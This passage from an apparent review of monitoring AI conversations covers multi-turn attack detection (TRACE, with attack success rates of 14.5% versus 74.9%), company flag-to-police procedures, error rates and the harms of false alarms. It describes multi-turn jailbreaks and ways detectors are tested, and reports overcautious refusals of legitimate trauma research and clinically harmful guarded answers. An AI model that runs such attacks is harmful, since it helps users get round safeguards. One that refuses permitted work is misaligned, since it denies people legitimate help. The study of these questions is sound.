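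In the tests with five and ten rounds, half the samples were hostile, so guessing would get 50% right. The better models were almost as accurate with five rounds as with ten. With one round, every model without special training judged the adviser harmless every time. That judgment is sensible because a single piece of bad advice could be an honest mistake. Newer models may need fewer rounds, but a single piece of bad advice would be ambiguous for them too.

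Fine-tuning on 50 examples reversed this caution, making flags more likely. Musaffar and colleagues then required several flagged rounds before an alert, and a threshold of three worked best, with about 78% accuracy. With a false-alarm rate of 18% per round, a helpful adviser would still have about a 26% chance of collecting three false flags within ten rounds, and about 85% within 25, if errors were independent.

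The detectors may also have had an easier task than intended. The paper describes them as working without the correct trivia answers, but the prompt in its appendix lists the correct answer for each round. A model could therefore count the adviser's mistakes, whereas a monitor of ordinary conversations has no list of correct answers to check against.

### A harmful direction and a harmless request

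Most of these systems make a yes-or-no decision, which works poorly for opening turns. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an assistant to score the conversation before each answer. The assistant looks for signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim to authority, and makes the best case for both an innocent and a hostile reading before assigning the score.

| Score | Conversation so far | Response |
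|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sign of harm | Full answer |
| 2 | Sensitive topic, believable innocent purpose | Full answer |
| 3 | Harmful direction, but the current request is harmless | Limited answer |
| 4 | Disguised request that only a harmful answer would satisfy | Decline or redirect |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Decline or redirect |

The score is at least 3 if the turns together show a harmful direction that no single turn would show. It rises to 4 if a natural, helpful answer to the current request would have to contain harmful material. At level 3, the assistant should explain the subject in general terms and leave out practical details that would advance a harmful plan, but it should not refuse. Miah and colleagues enforce this in training by penalizing a flat refusal at level 3 as heavily as a harmful answer.

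Turn 7 of the invented conversation, where the user mentions the woman who has stopped answering messages, could plausibly be rated level 3. The assistant could talk about why people break off contact and how to ask the police for a welfare check, without suggesting ways to trace her. The monitor should also keep the earlier turns in context, since the next request may clarify the user's intent. A report to the police would be premature.

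TRACE's behaviour over time suggests that the opening turns of an attack reveal little about intent. It found a sign of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at turn 1 and in 85% by turn 7. It answered fully 97% of the time at turn 1 and declined 76% of the time at turn 7. Seven kinds of multi-turn attack succeeded against it 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% against the same assistant without the training.

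In benign conversations, TRACE found almost no signs of manipulation at any turn, but most of the benign dialogues Miah and colleagues collected don't cover sensitive topics. TRACE also fully answered 93% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, though these were single prompts. Neither result shows how often a long, legitimate conversation about poisons or police tactics would gradually rise to level 3. A limited answer is a mild alert, and a toxicologist who kept getting one would consider it a false alarm.

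### Forecasts that can be withdrawn

Researchers who study online arguments have already worked on a similar problem. They try to predict, after each comment, whether a civil discussion will end in personal attacks. The discussion can calm down, so a forecast that was reasonable at the fifth comment may be out of date by the eighth.

The usual scores treat a discussion as flagged from the first alert onwards, whatever the model predicts later. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) adds a measure called Forecast Recovery, which looks at forecasts of hostility that the model later withdraws. A withdrawal is correct if the discussion stays civil and incorrect if it turns hostile. The paper reports both rates because a model that withdrew forecasts at random would also withdraw many false alarms. It found that the measure separates advanced models from simple ones that cannot process context,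 which accuracy and F1 largely fail to do.

When the model withdraws a forecast, a moderator can stop watching the discussion, but a participant warned about the other person may already have become more hostile.

In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) describe a system that, when a discussion becomes tense, simulates how it might continue and holds back the alert if recovery looks plausible. This substantially reduced false alarms without making the forecasts less accurate. SafeDream instead uses simulation to alert earlier. When the evidence is inconclusive, it simulates eight hostile and eight benign continuations, each three turns long, and alerts if the hostile ones would raise the risk much more than the benign ones.

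Which is better depends on what the monitor can still do later. Holding back an alert is safer for a monitor that can still block the assistant's next answer than for one that watches grooming chats. Recovery also means something different in those chats. People who are arguing may really calm down, but an offender who returns to small talk after a sexual remark may only be waiting for the child to relax.

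## What is known about monitors in use

In an experiment, researchers know which conversations are harmful, so they can count a monitor's mistakes. A company that monitors live chats often never learns whether an alert was right, and it rarely publishes what it does learn. Since August 2025, OpenAI has described its procedures for ChatGPT in a series of posts. It explains fairly well how a flag leads to action, but gives much less information about how often the monitors are wrong.

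### From a flag to an action

According to OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety, its process for handling violence starts with automated systems that look for possible violations using classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and other tools. When these systems flag a conversation or an account, trained staff read the exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop the person from opening new ones.

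The deeper investigation is for a small group of cases that may involve serious real-world harm. Staff rate the risk using "structured criteria", with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time.

Self-harm cases go to family or friends instead. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Parents cannot read the conversations. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) also mentions that OpenAI may share information about a teenager with emergency responders. Adults can nominate a trusted contact, who has to accept the role. According to OpenAI's May 2026 post on the feature, if the monitor detects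 a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short notice that self-harm came up, without quoting the chat.

The user therefore sees the warning before any human has checked the flag, so the reviewer can prevent a mistaken alert to the contact but not a mistaken warning to the user.

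Other actions need no reviewer. OpenAI said on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). Users whose chats keep ending this way may temporarily lose access to their accounts. People who look for child sexual abuse material get a warning, lose the conversation and have to wait 24 hours before using ChatGPT again, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeated attempts can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

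OpenAI publishes its conditions for these actions in words, and its posts leave open how staff or software apply them.

| Action | Published condition | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Automated systems flag a possible violation | The score that triggers a flag |
| Ending a chat | Signs of fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone | What counts as a sign |
| Pausing an account over violence | ChatGPT has ended multiple chats | How many chats, and how long the pause lasts |
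| Notice to a parent | Possible signs of acute distress, confirmed by reviewers | Which signs are enough |
| Notice to a trusted contact | A serious safety concern about self-harm, confirmed by reviewers | Which signs are enough |
| Report to the police | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The structured criteria |

OpenAI has good reason not to publish an exact score, since a user who knows it can try to stay below it. But without the scores or the resulting error rates, outsiders cannot tell how much evidence OpenAI requires for "imminent and credible", or whether it has changed that requirement from month to month.

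Anthropic's public documents, as summarised in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), describe an apparently similar procedure for its assistant Claude, with specialised classifiers that work in real time, backed by human review. Anthropic generally gives user information to the authorities only when the law requires it, but makes an exception if it believes that someone faces imminent physical harm or death and that quick disclosure may help to prevent it. This exception is close to OpenAI's condition for a police report, and just as open to interpretation.

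### How long a review takes

Human review adds a delay that the research scores leave out. A monitor that flags a chat at message 30 has a latency of 30, whether a reviewer reads it a minute later or the next day. OpenAI aims to review possible notices to trusted contacts in under an hour, but gives no figure for how often it succeeds. In an hour, a user who sends one message a minute can add 60 messages to the conversation.

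Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages they had to go through. A more sensitive monitor would lengthen their queue, so help could reach users later even if the monitor flagged them a few messages sooner, unless the company also hired more reviewers.

### Evidence from earlier chats

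A monitor that only sees the current conversation misses a user who spreads the evidence over several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy called safety summaries. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about warning signs in a conversation, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only if they bear on a serious safety concern. So far the notes cover self-harm and harm to others.

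In the statistical terms used earlier, a safety summary lets the running total of evidence start above zero. In the invented conversation, a summary of earlier messages in which the user raged at the young woman for leaving could justify caution at turn 1, when the questions about location sharing reveal nothing about his intent. A mistaken summary would put a benign user under suspicion at the start of every new chat. OpenAI had the summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so at least some contained errors or unsupported statements.

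OpenAI now plans to make more use of such evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes in detail the October post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. ChatGPT is to respond "more conservatively" when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence and the information could be misused. This resembles the limited answers that Miah and colleagues trained their assistant to give. OpenAI does not define the warning signs and says it is still working on recognising them reliably.

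OpenAI will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems even if they show no sign of violent intent, because the restriction is based on age rather than intent. It applies from the first message, so there is no delay, but every teenager with an innocent question gets the limited answer. It also depends on another classifier, which estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says that the company automatically moves anyone it estimates to be under 18 to the teenage version. Adults can leave that version by proving their age, but the October post has no figures on how many have to.

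### Long conversations

A long chat should give a monitor more evidence, but it can also weaken the assistant's own safeguards. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then give a harmful answer many messages later. The company also found that classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

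Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations, on a test of scenarios chosen because models were likely to fail them. In May 2026, the company announced that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

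These results cannot come from equally difficult tests, because a rate of 95% cannot rise by half without passing 100%. If the 50% is a relative gain, the earlier model gave a safe response in at most two thirds of the May test cases. If it means 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. The May test was probably harder, since OpenAI says it designed the test around risks that become clear only gradually. The safeguards did improve, but a model can be reliable when a person states their intent and still fail when they only hint at it.

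For risks spread over several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, were 39% for self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI also compared ordinary chats with and without the safety summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference, which is mild evidence that the summaries do little damage in everyday use. The comparison is a poor test of how they affect hard negatives, such as a crime novelist's chats, because these make up only a small part of ordinary traffic.

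### Estimates of people at risk

OpenAI's October 2025 post is also the source of the estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million users. The share of messages with explicit or implicit signs is smaller, at 0.05%. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. Neither of the company's two May 2026 posts on sensitive conversations updates these figures.

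The estimates depend on detectors that make mistakes. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a great deal. In a footnote, it says it has to "tolerate some false positives" to get useful recall, and compares its system to a medical test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones. It therefore acknowledges the base-rate problem described earlier, but does not publish its system's precision or recall.

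When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses to conversations about mental health, they agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging the responses rather than the users' state, but clinicians asked which conversations deserved an alert would probably disagree to a similar degree. That would limit how precisely a company could measure its monitor's errors.

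### A test of parental alerts

In October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media published an outside test of one of these monitors. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the group rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and found failures in five areas. One of its complaints concerned alerts to parents.

According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), testers sent ChatGPT 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged that 251 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline number. The test produced two notices to parents, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. No more notices followed as the sensitive conversations continued.

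The rate of two out of 251, less than 1%, is not the monitor's recall. A prompt can warrant a helpline number without warranting a message to the parents, which OpenAI reserves for acute distress. Several prompts may also belong to one conversation, which would need only one notice. To calculate recall, the psychiatrists would have had to judge which conversations called for a notice.

Another part of the test is more informative. The researchers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and held conversations about the same subjects for up to an hour. They received no alerts. If the monitor caught half of such cases, the chance of no alerts from 13 accounts would be 0.5¹³, or about 1 in 8,000. Even if it caught only 20%, the chance would be about 1 in 18.

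OpenAI disputes the findings. It says that much of the testing took place before it had fully launched its family controls, and that linking two accounts can take several hours because it must check that the adult is the parent. For linked accounts, it has committed to notifying parents of a perceived risk in less than an hour. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours without producing an alert.

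That reply weakens the objection but does not refute it, because "several hours" may mean more than three. Repeating the test on accounts linked for a week would settle the question. But the delay also matters to families, because a parent may link the accounts on the same evening that a child seems to be in trouble.

Common Sense Media also concluded that the alerts seemed to depend partly on an account's history, not just on how serious the messages were. If so, tests on new accounts understate how well the monitor works for a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months. A monitor that relies on history will raise fewer false alarms over a single dark remark, but it will miss a teenager whose first conversation is already a crisis. The test did not measure how often parents of teenagers in no danger receive a notice, so it could not show whether this tradeoff is worthwhile.

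### Over 200 referrals in a quarter

OpenAI also reports in the October post that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. It says these are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI does not give an earlier figure for comparison or name the countries or agencies involved. It also does not say how many referrals led to an arrest, or how many users or conversations the cases came from. The number could have risen because more people discussed violence, because the monitor improved, or because the company lowered its threshold, and each explanation would mean something very different for benign users.

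OpenAI links to news reports of two cases as examples. One is a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whose chats over two months allegedly set out plans to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His custody must have begun around 20 June, so OpenAI's referral was probably not one of the 200 it made in the third quarter.

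The farmer's lawyer denies the accusation and says that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's answers. The answers would help to show whether a violent sentence is a plan or continues a story that the assistant helped to write. An arrest is therefore weak evidence that an alert was correct.

### An unreported account and a reported one

The Tumbler Ridge case shows the risk of not reporting a flagged user to the police. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and injured 27 in this small town in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that an automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and sent it to human review. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had found no "credible and imminent planning".

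About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some recommended reporting it, but the company's leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised to the town.

The monitor flagged the account about eight months before the attack, which would be a success under the measures used in research, such as ERDE and latency-weighted F1. The failure was in deciding what to do about the flag. The people who read the conversations disagreed about what the messages meant, so a better classifier might not have helped.

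The ban also ended OpenAI's monitoring of that account, and the company did not discover the shooter's second account until after the police had named the shooter. Continued monitoring can provide more evidence, whereas a ban without a report may just move the user somewhere unmonitored.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI had changed its rules in the months before the letter and would report the same account if it were discovered today. That is easier to say once the outcome is known. The letter omits the important figure, which is how many other accounts would meet the new criteria even though their owners would never attack anyone.

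Anthropic reportedly made the opposite choice in September 2026. According to Tech Times UK's account of the arrest report, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude on 26 September that she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning, she mentioned a new gun and a "last chance". Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them and the company informed the police. Officers detained the woman at her home without incident. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that she was charged with making a written threat of violence, a felony in Florida. The sheriff said she had used Claude like a "diary". Anthropic has not confirmed how it handled the case.

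| | Tumbler Ridge | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic, according to the arrest report |
| Date of the messages or flag | June 2025 | September 2026 |
| Known content | No imminent planning, in OpenAI's judgement at the time | A target, a gun and a hint that time was short |
| Decision after human review | Ban, no police report | Police report |
| What followed | A mass shooting about eight months later | An arrest and a felony charge |
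| Still unknown | Whether a report would have prevented the attack | Whether the woman would have attacked anyone |

The woman's messages, as quoted in the arrest report, would meet almost any threshold for reporting her to the police. The case is therefore a weak test of early detection, where evidence is by definition limited. The charge concerns the written threat, so it does not establish whether she was dangerous. The company has not published the conversation in either case, so outsiders cannot check at which message the evidence became sufficient.

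Known cases also make a misleading sample. The public learns of a missed case when someone dies, and of a report to the police when it leads to an arrest. If officers visit a person, find nothing and leave, there may be no news story, so news coverage can't provide a reliable estimate of a monitor's precision.

### Error rates for detecting child abuse

Companies publish more about errors in detecting images of child sexual abuse. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a new image classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. According to Newsroom America, the company estimates that the classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If so, precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, rises by a factor of about 1.9 (1 ÷ 0.52). The actual precision is still unknown, because it could have risen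 from 5% to about 10% or from 45% to about 87%.

Two of OpenAI's partners provided absolute figures. At fal, which tested the classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The first figure is close to precision and the second to recall, but they come from different companies and material, so they do not describe one system's performance.

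Images are also an easier problem than grooming. A reviewer can usually judge an image by itself, while an adult's message asking a child about school becomes suspicious only when read with other messages. The European Commission's impact assessment for its 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse cites Microsoft's reported accuracy of 88% for its grooming detector, Project Artemis. This meant that human reviewers rejected 12 of every 100 conversations it flagged.

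That "accuracy" is precision, and it is remarkably high for such a rare offence. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves grooming and the detector catches half of these. At 88% precision, it would raise 50 correct alerts and only about 7 false ones in 100,000 conversations. By comparison, An and colleagues' monitor flagged 56 of fewer than 12,000 normal chats. Microsoft's detector may be much better, or it may flag only blatant cases and miss most of the others. We can't tell which from precision alone, or how many messages the offender had sent before the alert.

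### Figures that companies could publish

OpenAI could produce some of the missing figures with little extra work. Its reviewers already read flagged conversations, so the company could publish the share of flags that they dismiss. It could also have them mark the first message that justified concern, then report how many messages passed between that message and the flag, and how many hours passed between that message and any action. Reviewers can be wrong, as the disagreement over the Tumbler Ridge account shows, but their decisions would give an estimate of false alarms and delay.

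Missed cases are much harder to count because they are among the conversations that nobody flagged. In the invented example of 100,000 conversations, the monitor left 98,882 unflagged, including 30 harmful ones. Reviewers would have to read about 3,300 unflagged conversations to find one missed case, and hundreds of thousands to estimate recall reasonably precisely. They would also be reading the private chats of people who had given no cause for suspicion.

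OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 that will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It is to include anonymised examples and data on how well the safeguards work. The company has not said which data, and Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of chats ChatGPT ends or the error rate of its age estimates.

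## What mistaken and premature alerts cost the people flagged

AI companies publish little about how often their monitors are wrong, and even less about what happens to the people wrongly flagged. The harm to those people depends on how the operator responds, so an operator needs much stronger evidence to file a police report than to show a helpline message. Decision theory gives a rule for how much evidence each action requires.

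Let p be the probability that the person is harmful or at risk, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the monitor acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × M. Acting is better when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the monitor should act once p passes 10%.

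M includes only the harm that this action would have prevented. A helpline message that nobody follows up prevents no harm, so leaving it out does no harm either. Some actions also hurt people who really are at risk, and that harm must be subtracted from M. An action that does those people more harm than good isn't justified, however strong the evidence.

### Questions and helpline messages

A clarifying question is the mildest alert. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 about chatbots that refuse to discuss mental health. Users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. Professionals compared this with their own practice, where a therapist asks about a plan, the means and earlier attempts, and becomes more concerned with each yes.

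These are preferences, and the study did not test whether questions help. But a question has an advantage over the other actions because the answer is evidence. If the user explains that a worrying remark was a song lyric, or admits to having chosen a date, the probability of harm may shift more than it would over ten turns of waiting. The answer is less reliable when the user has a reason to lie, as a stalker does.

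Chatbots already show helpline messages almost automatically. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested 17 chatbots with 2,550 scripted conversations that each opened with a statement about suicidal thoughts. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them, even when the statement was as indirect as a wish never to wake up. California has required companion chatbots to make such referrals since January 2026. The scripts contained no benign openings, so the test doesn't measure how often chatbots offer a helpline to people who don't need one.

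Suggestions to seek professional or crisis help seem to change little by themselves. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis help, and most approved of it. But the suggestion had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). People whose chatbot suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00). The survey can't establish cause and effect, since chatbots may suggest friends more often to people who have mentioned having them.

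*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it, and the repetition made one person more upset. Still, 60% took some other helpful step, such as doing a coping exercise, talking with a friend or requesting professional care. More than half had never tried a helpline before, so this group was unlikely to start using one. The paper cites earlier research that found helplines reduce the immediate risk for people who call.

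Chatbots differ greatly in how they respond when a user declines outside help. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, the simulated user declined it up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, though it kept asking whether the user was safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always kept recommending it through all ten. The chatbots asked what was stopping the user from seeking outside help in only 2% of the replies that urged it. Nobody has tested which approach gets more people to accept help, but a chatbot that persists can give a benign user who made a dark joke ten mild false alarms instead of one.

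People at higher risk also seem less keen on escalation. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to a statement of suicidal thoughts. Three offered crisis resources or a handover to a person, and three continued the conversation. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the resources and handovers an average of 1.30 places higher than the other three. For people with at least two markers of risk, the difference was 0.07 places. These preferences don't show which replies keep people safe, but they affect whether people will accept the help.

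### Guarded answers and refusals

More guarded answers can undermine help that depends on talking about painful things. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients deliberately relive a memory. In the most severe scenarios, three of the models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, although all four were good at acknowledging distress. Their mistakes included calming the patient during the exercise, giving false reassurance and inserting crisis resources.

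Language models did the scoring, and no patients took part. An assistant may also be right to calm the user when it cannot tell whether they are doing a supervised exercise or are alone at night. The result is therefore a stronger argument against guarded answers in tools for therapists than in general chatbots.

Ordinary users have a related complaint about generic or repetitive replies. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 81% had received such replies, and most of those people said that AI should not respond that way. Receiving them was correlated with worse outcomes (0.37), even after adjustment for distress and suicidal thoughts. Help with organising one's thoughts was correlated with delaying action on suicidal or self-harm urges (0.39, among the 98 people who answered that question).

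Guarded answers may not feel milder than refusals. One user told Tang and colleagues that she preferred an open refusal because she could at least recognise it, whereas stock phrases in a seemingly normal reply were "camouflaged". Others described refusals as shaming. When one man remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, he received a notice that the chatbot could not give medical advice, and he began to wonder what the company would do with what he had said.

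On average, participants judged refusals less harshly than these stories suggest. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated refusal scenarios 3.6 on average and professionals rated them 4.1, both close to the midpoint of 4. Both groups expected the effects to be better in the long term than in the first hours. One user was angry at a refusal but later concluded that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. The scenarios came mainly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so typical refusals may do less harm than the ones rated.

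There is little direct evidence on whether people disclose less after an alert. One of the users interviewed moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after several refusals. A clinician who sometimes has to report a client's suicidal plans said clients often become upset and decide to tell her nothing more, so that she won't call the police again. She can try to repair the relationship in later sessions, but she doubted a chatbot could. None of these studies compared what users wrote before and after an alert.

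If people do disclose less after an alert, a premature alert can harm someone who really is at risk. The person gets an offer of help before they are ready to accept it, then withholds the messages that would have justified a better offer later. ERDE and latency-weighted F1 would both score this alert as an early success.

### Human review and notices to parents

The best evidence on more serious actions comes from American schools, where software scans what students write on school accounts and devices. The comparison with AI assistants is imperfect because students often have no choice about using these accounts, and the software scans essays and photographs as well as chats. But the schools' records show what happens when an alert reaches an adult with power over the person flagged.

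*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that a program called Gaggle sent the Lawrence, Kansas, school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, and more than 200 false alarms came from homework. According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says that trained staff check flagged material before it reaches a school, but a lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that outside contractors do this work. If anyone did check the alerts, most of those that reached the district were still nonissues.

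The school called photography students to the principal's office because Gaggle had supposedly detected nudity in their pictures. The software had already deleted the files from their accounts, so only students with their own copies could show that it was wrong. Another student set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts and has since replaced Gaggle with a cheaper product, according to Kansas Reflector's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*.

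False alarms also take up the time of staff who should be helping students. Within weeks of Gaggle's introduction, Lawrence staff had received nearly 190 alerts, many of them outside school hours. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that the superintendent admitted staff were unprepared and overwhelmed. A journalism teacher told the school board that students now saw administrators as spies instead of trusted adults, according to the student newspaper LHS Budget (2024). If she is right, some students will be less willing to ask those adults for help, a harm that counts of false alarms don't include.

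In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of the district's enrolment, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. A school counsellor there defended even the less serious alerts because they let her meet students she might not otherwise have known. That benefit depends on the alert leading to a friendly conversation. But at least six Vancouver students may have been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or struggling with their gender, according to *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*.

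Those six cases are the closest available evidence on what a notice to a parent could do. OpenAI's notices to trusted contacts do not quote the chat, which lowers the risk, but a worried parent will ask what the chat was about. One of the people who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues was LGBTQ+, had not told family or friends, and used a chatbot because they lived in a homophobic area. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62% of participants turned to AI partly because they did not want to burden or worry another person. A notice to a relative causes the worry they were trying to avoid. It might still save some of them, because a relative, unlike a chatbot, can stay with a person in danger. Only a study of families who received such notices could establish how often each outcome happens.

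### Reports to the police

In August 2023, Gaggle flagged a message from a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. Her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, and when one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Her parents' lawsuit says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, had a psychologist evaluate her and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school should have treated the message as a "teachable moment".

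The earlier messages explained the joke, so a monitor that read the whole chat might have avoided the alert. The school might have avoided the arrest by talking to the girl first. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a law in effect makes schools take the most serious action on almost no evidence.

Police also respond to alerts about self-harm. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these children may have been in serious danger, but the figures do not show how many. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, said that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and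 damaging.

A welfare check, in which officers visit a person to see whether they are safe, carries similar risks. Tang and colleagues note that American crisis lines may trace a caller's location and send the police if they detect imminent danger. They also cite news reports of police responses to mental health calls that ended badly, especially in marginalised communities. These reports show that a check can harm the person it is meant to protect, but they don't establish how often this happens.

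Fear of these consequences also affects people nobody has reported. One user told Tang and colleagues that she avoided the 988 crisis line because of the risk of a welfare check. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent's husband had Alzheimer's disease and would have had nobody to look after him if she went into hospital. If users come to expect chatbots to report them to the police, some may stop talking to chatbots too.

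Early police action against grooming could prevent an assault, but Vogt and colleagues say their own models are not ready for real use.

### Who gets flagged most

False alarms most often affect people who have good reasons to write about dark subjects. At Vancouver's school of arts and academics, about one student in four set off an alert, compared with one in ten across the district. One student there was flagged for a short story with a mildly violent scene. Older software made cruder mistakes of this kind, such as sending a Texas district an alert because a comic book artist had tweeted "I would die for you" about her cats (Herold, 2019).

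Survivors and the researchers who work with them have similar trouble with AI assistants. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) reports that language models refused an average of 44% of requests to label themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence, often because the survivors' descriptions were too graphic. Therapists and virologists face the same problem when their work requires terms related to suicide or disease.

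The evidence on dialect is contradictory. In the interviews with survivors, African American English almost guaranteed a refusal when it included a racial slur, even though the speakers did not use the word as an insult. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream English.

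Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found the reverse in more than 24,000 responses from two small open models. Refusals increased when users said they were Black, but when the instruction was in African American English, refusals fell to almost zero and the answers were less sanitised. The study varied only a short instruction and took the rest of each prompt from Wikipedia, whereas the survivors' interviews contained long passages about violence and sex. Dialect might therefore cause false alarms in some conversations and misses in others. An operator would have to measure both for each group, because a low refusal rate can mean that the safeguards are missing real danger.

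### How well suicide can be predicted

The threshold rule needs a realistic value for p, and research on predicting suicide suggests that this value should not be high. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies of programs that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. Recall was 45% to 82%, but precision was only 6% to 17%. The programs were 6.5 to 9.9 times as likely to flag a person who went on to harm themselves as one who did not.

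Spittal and colleagues then calculated the precision of a slightly better program, with a ratio of 10, in different populations:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
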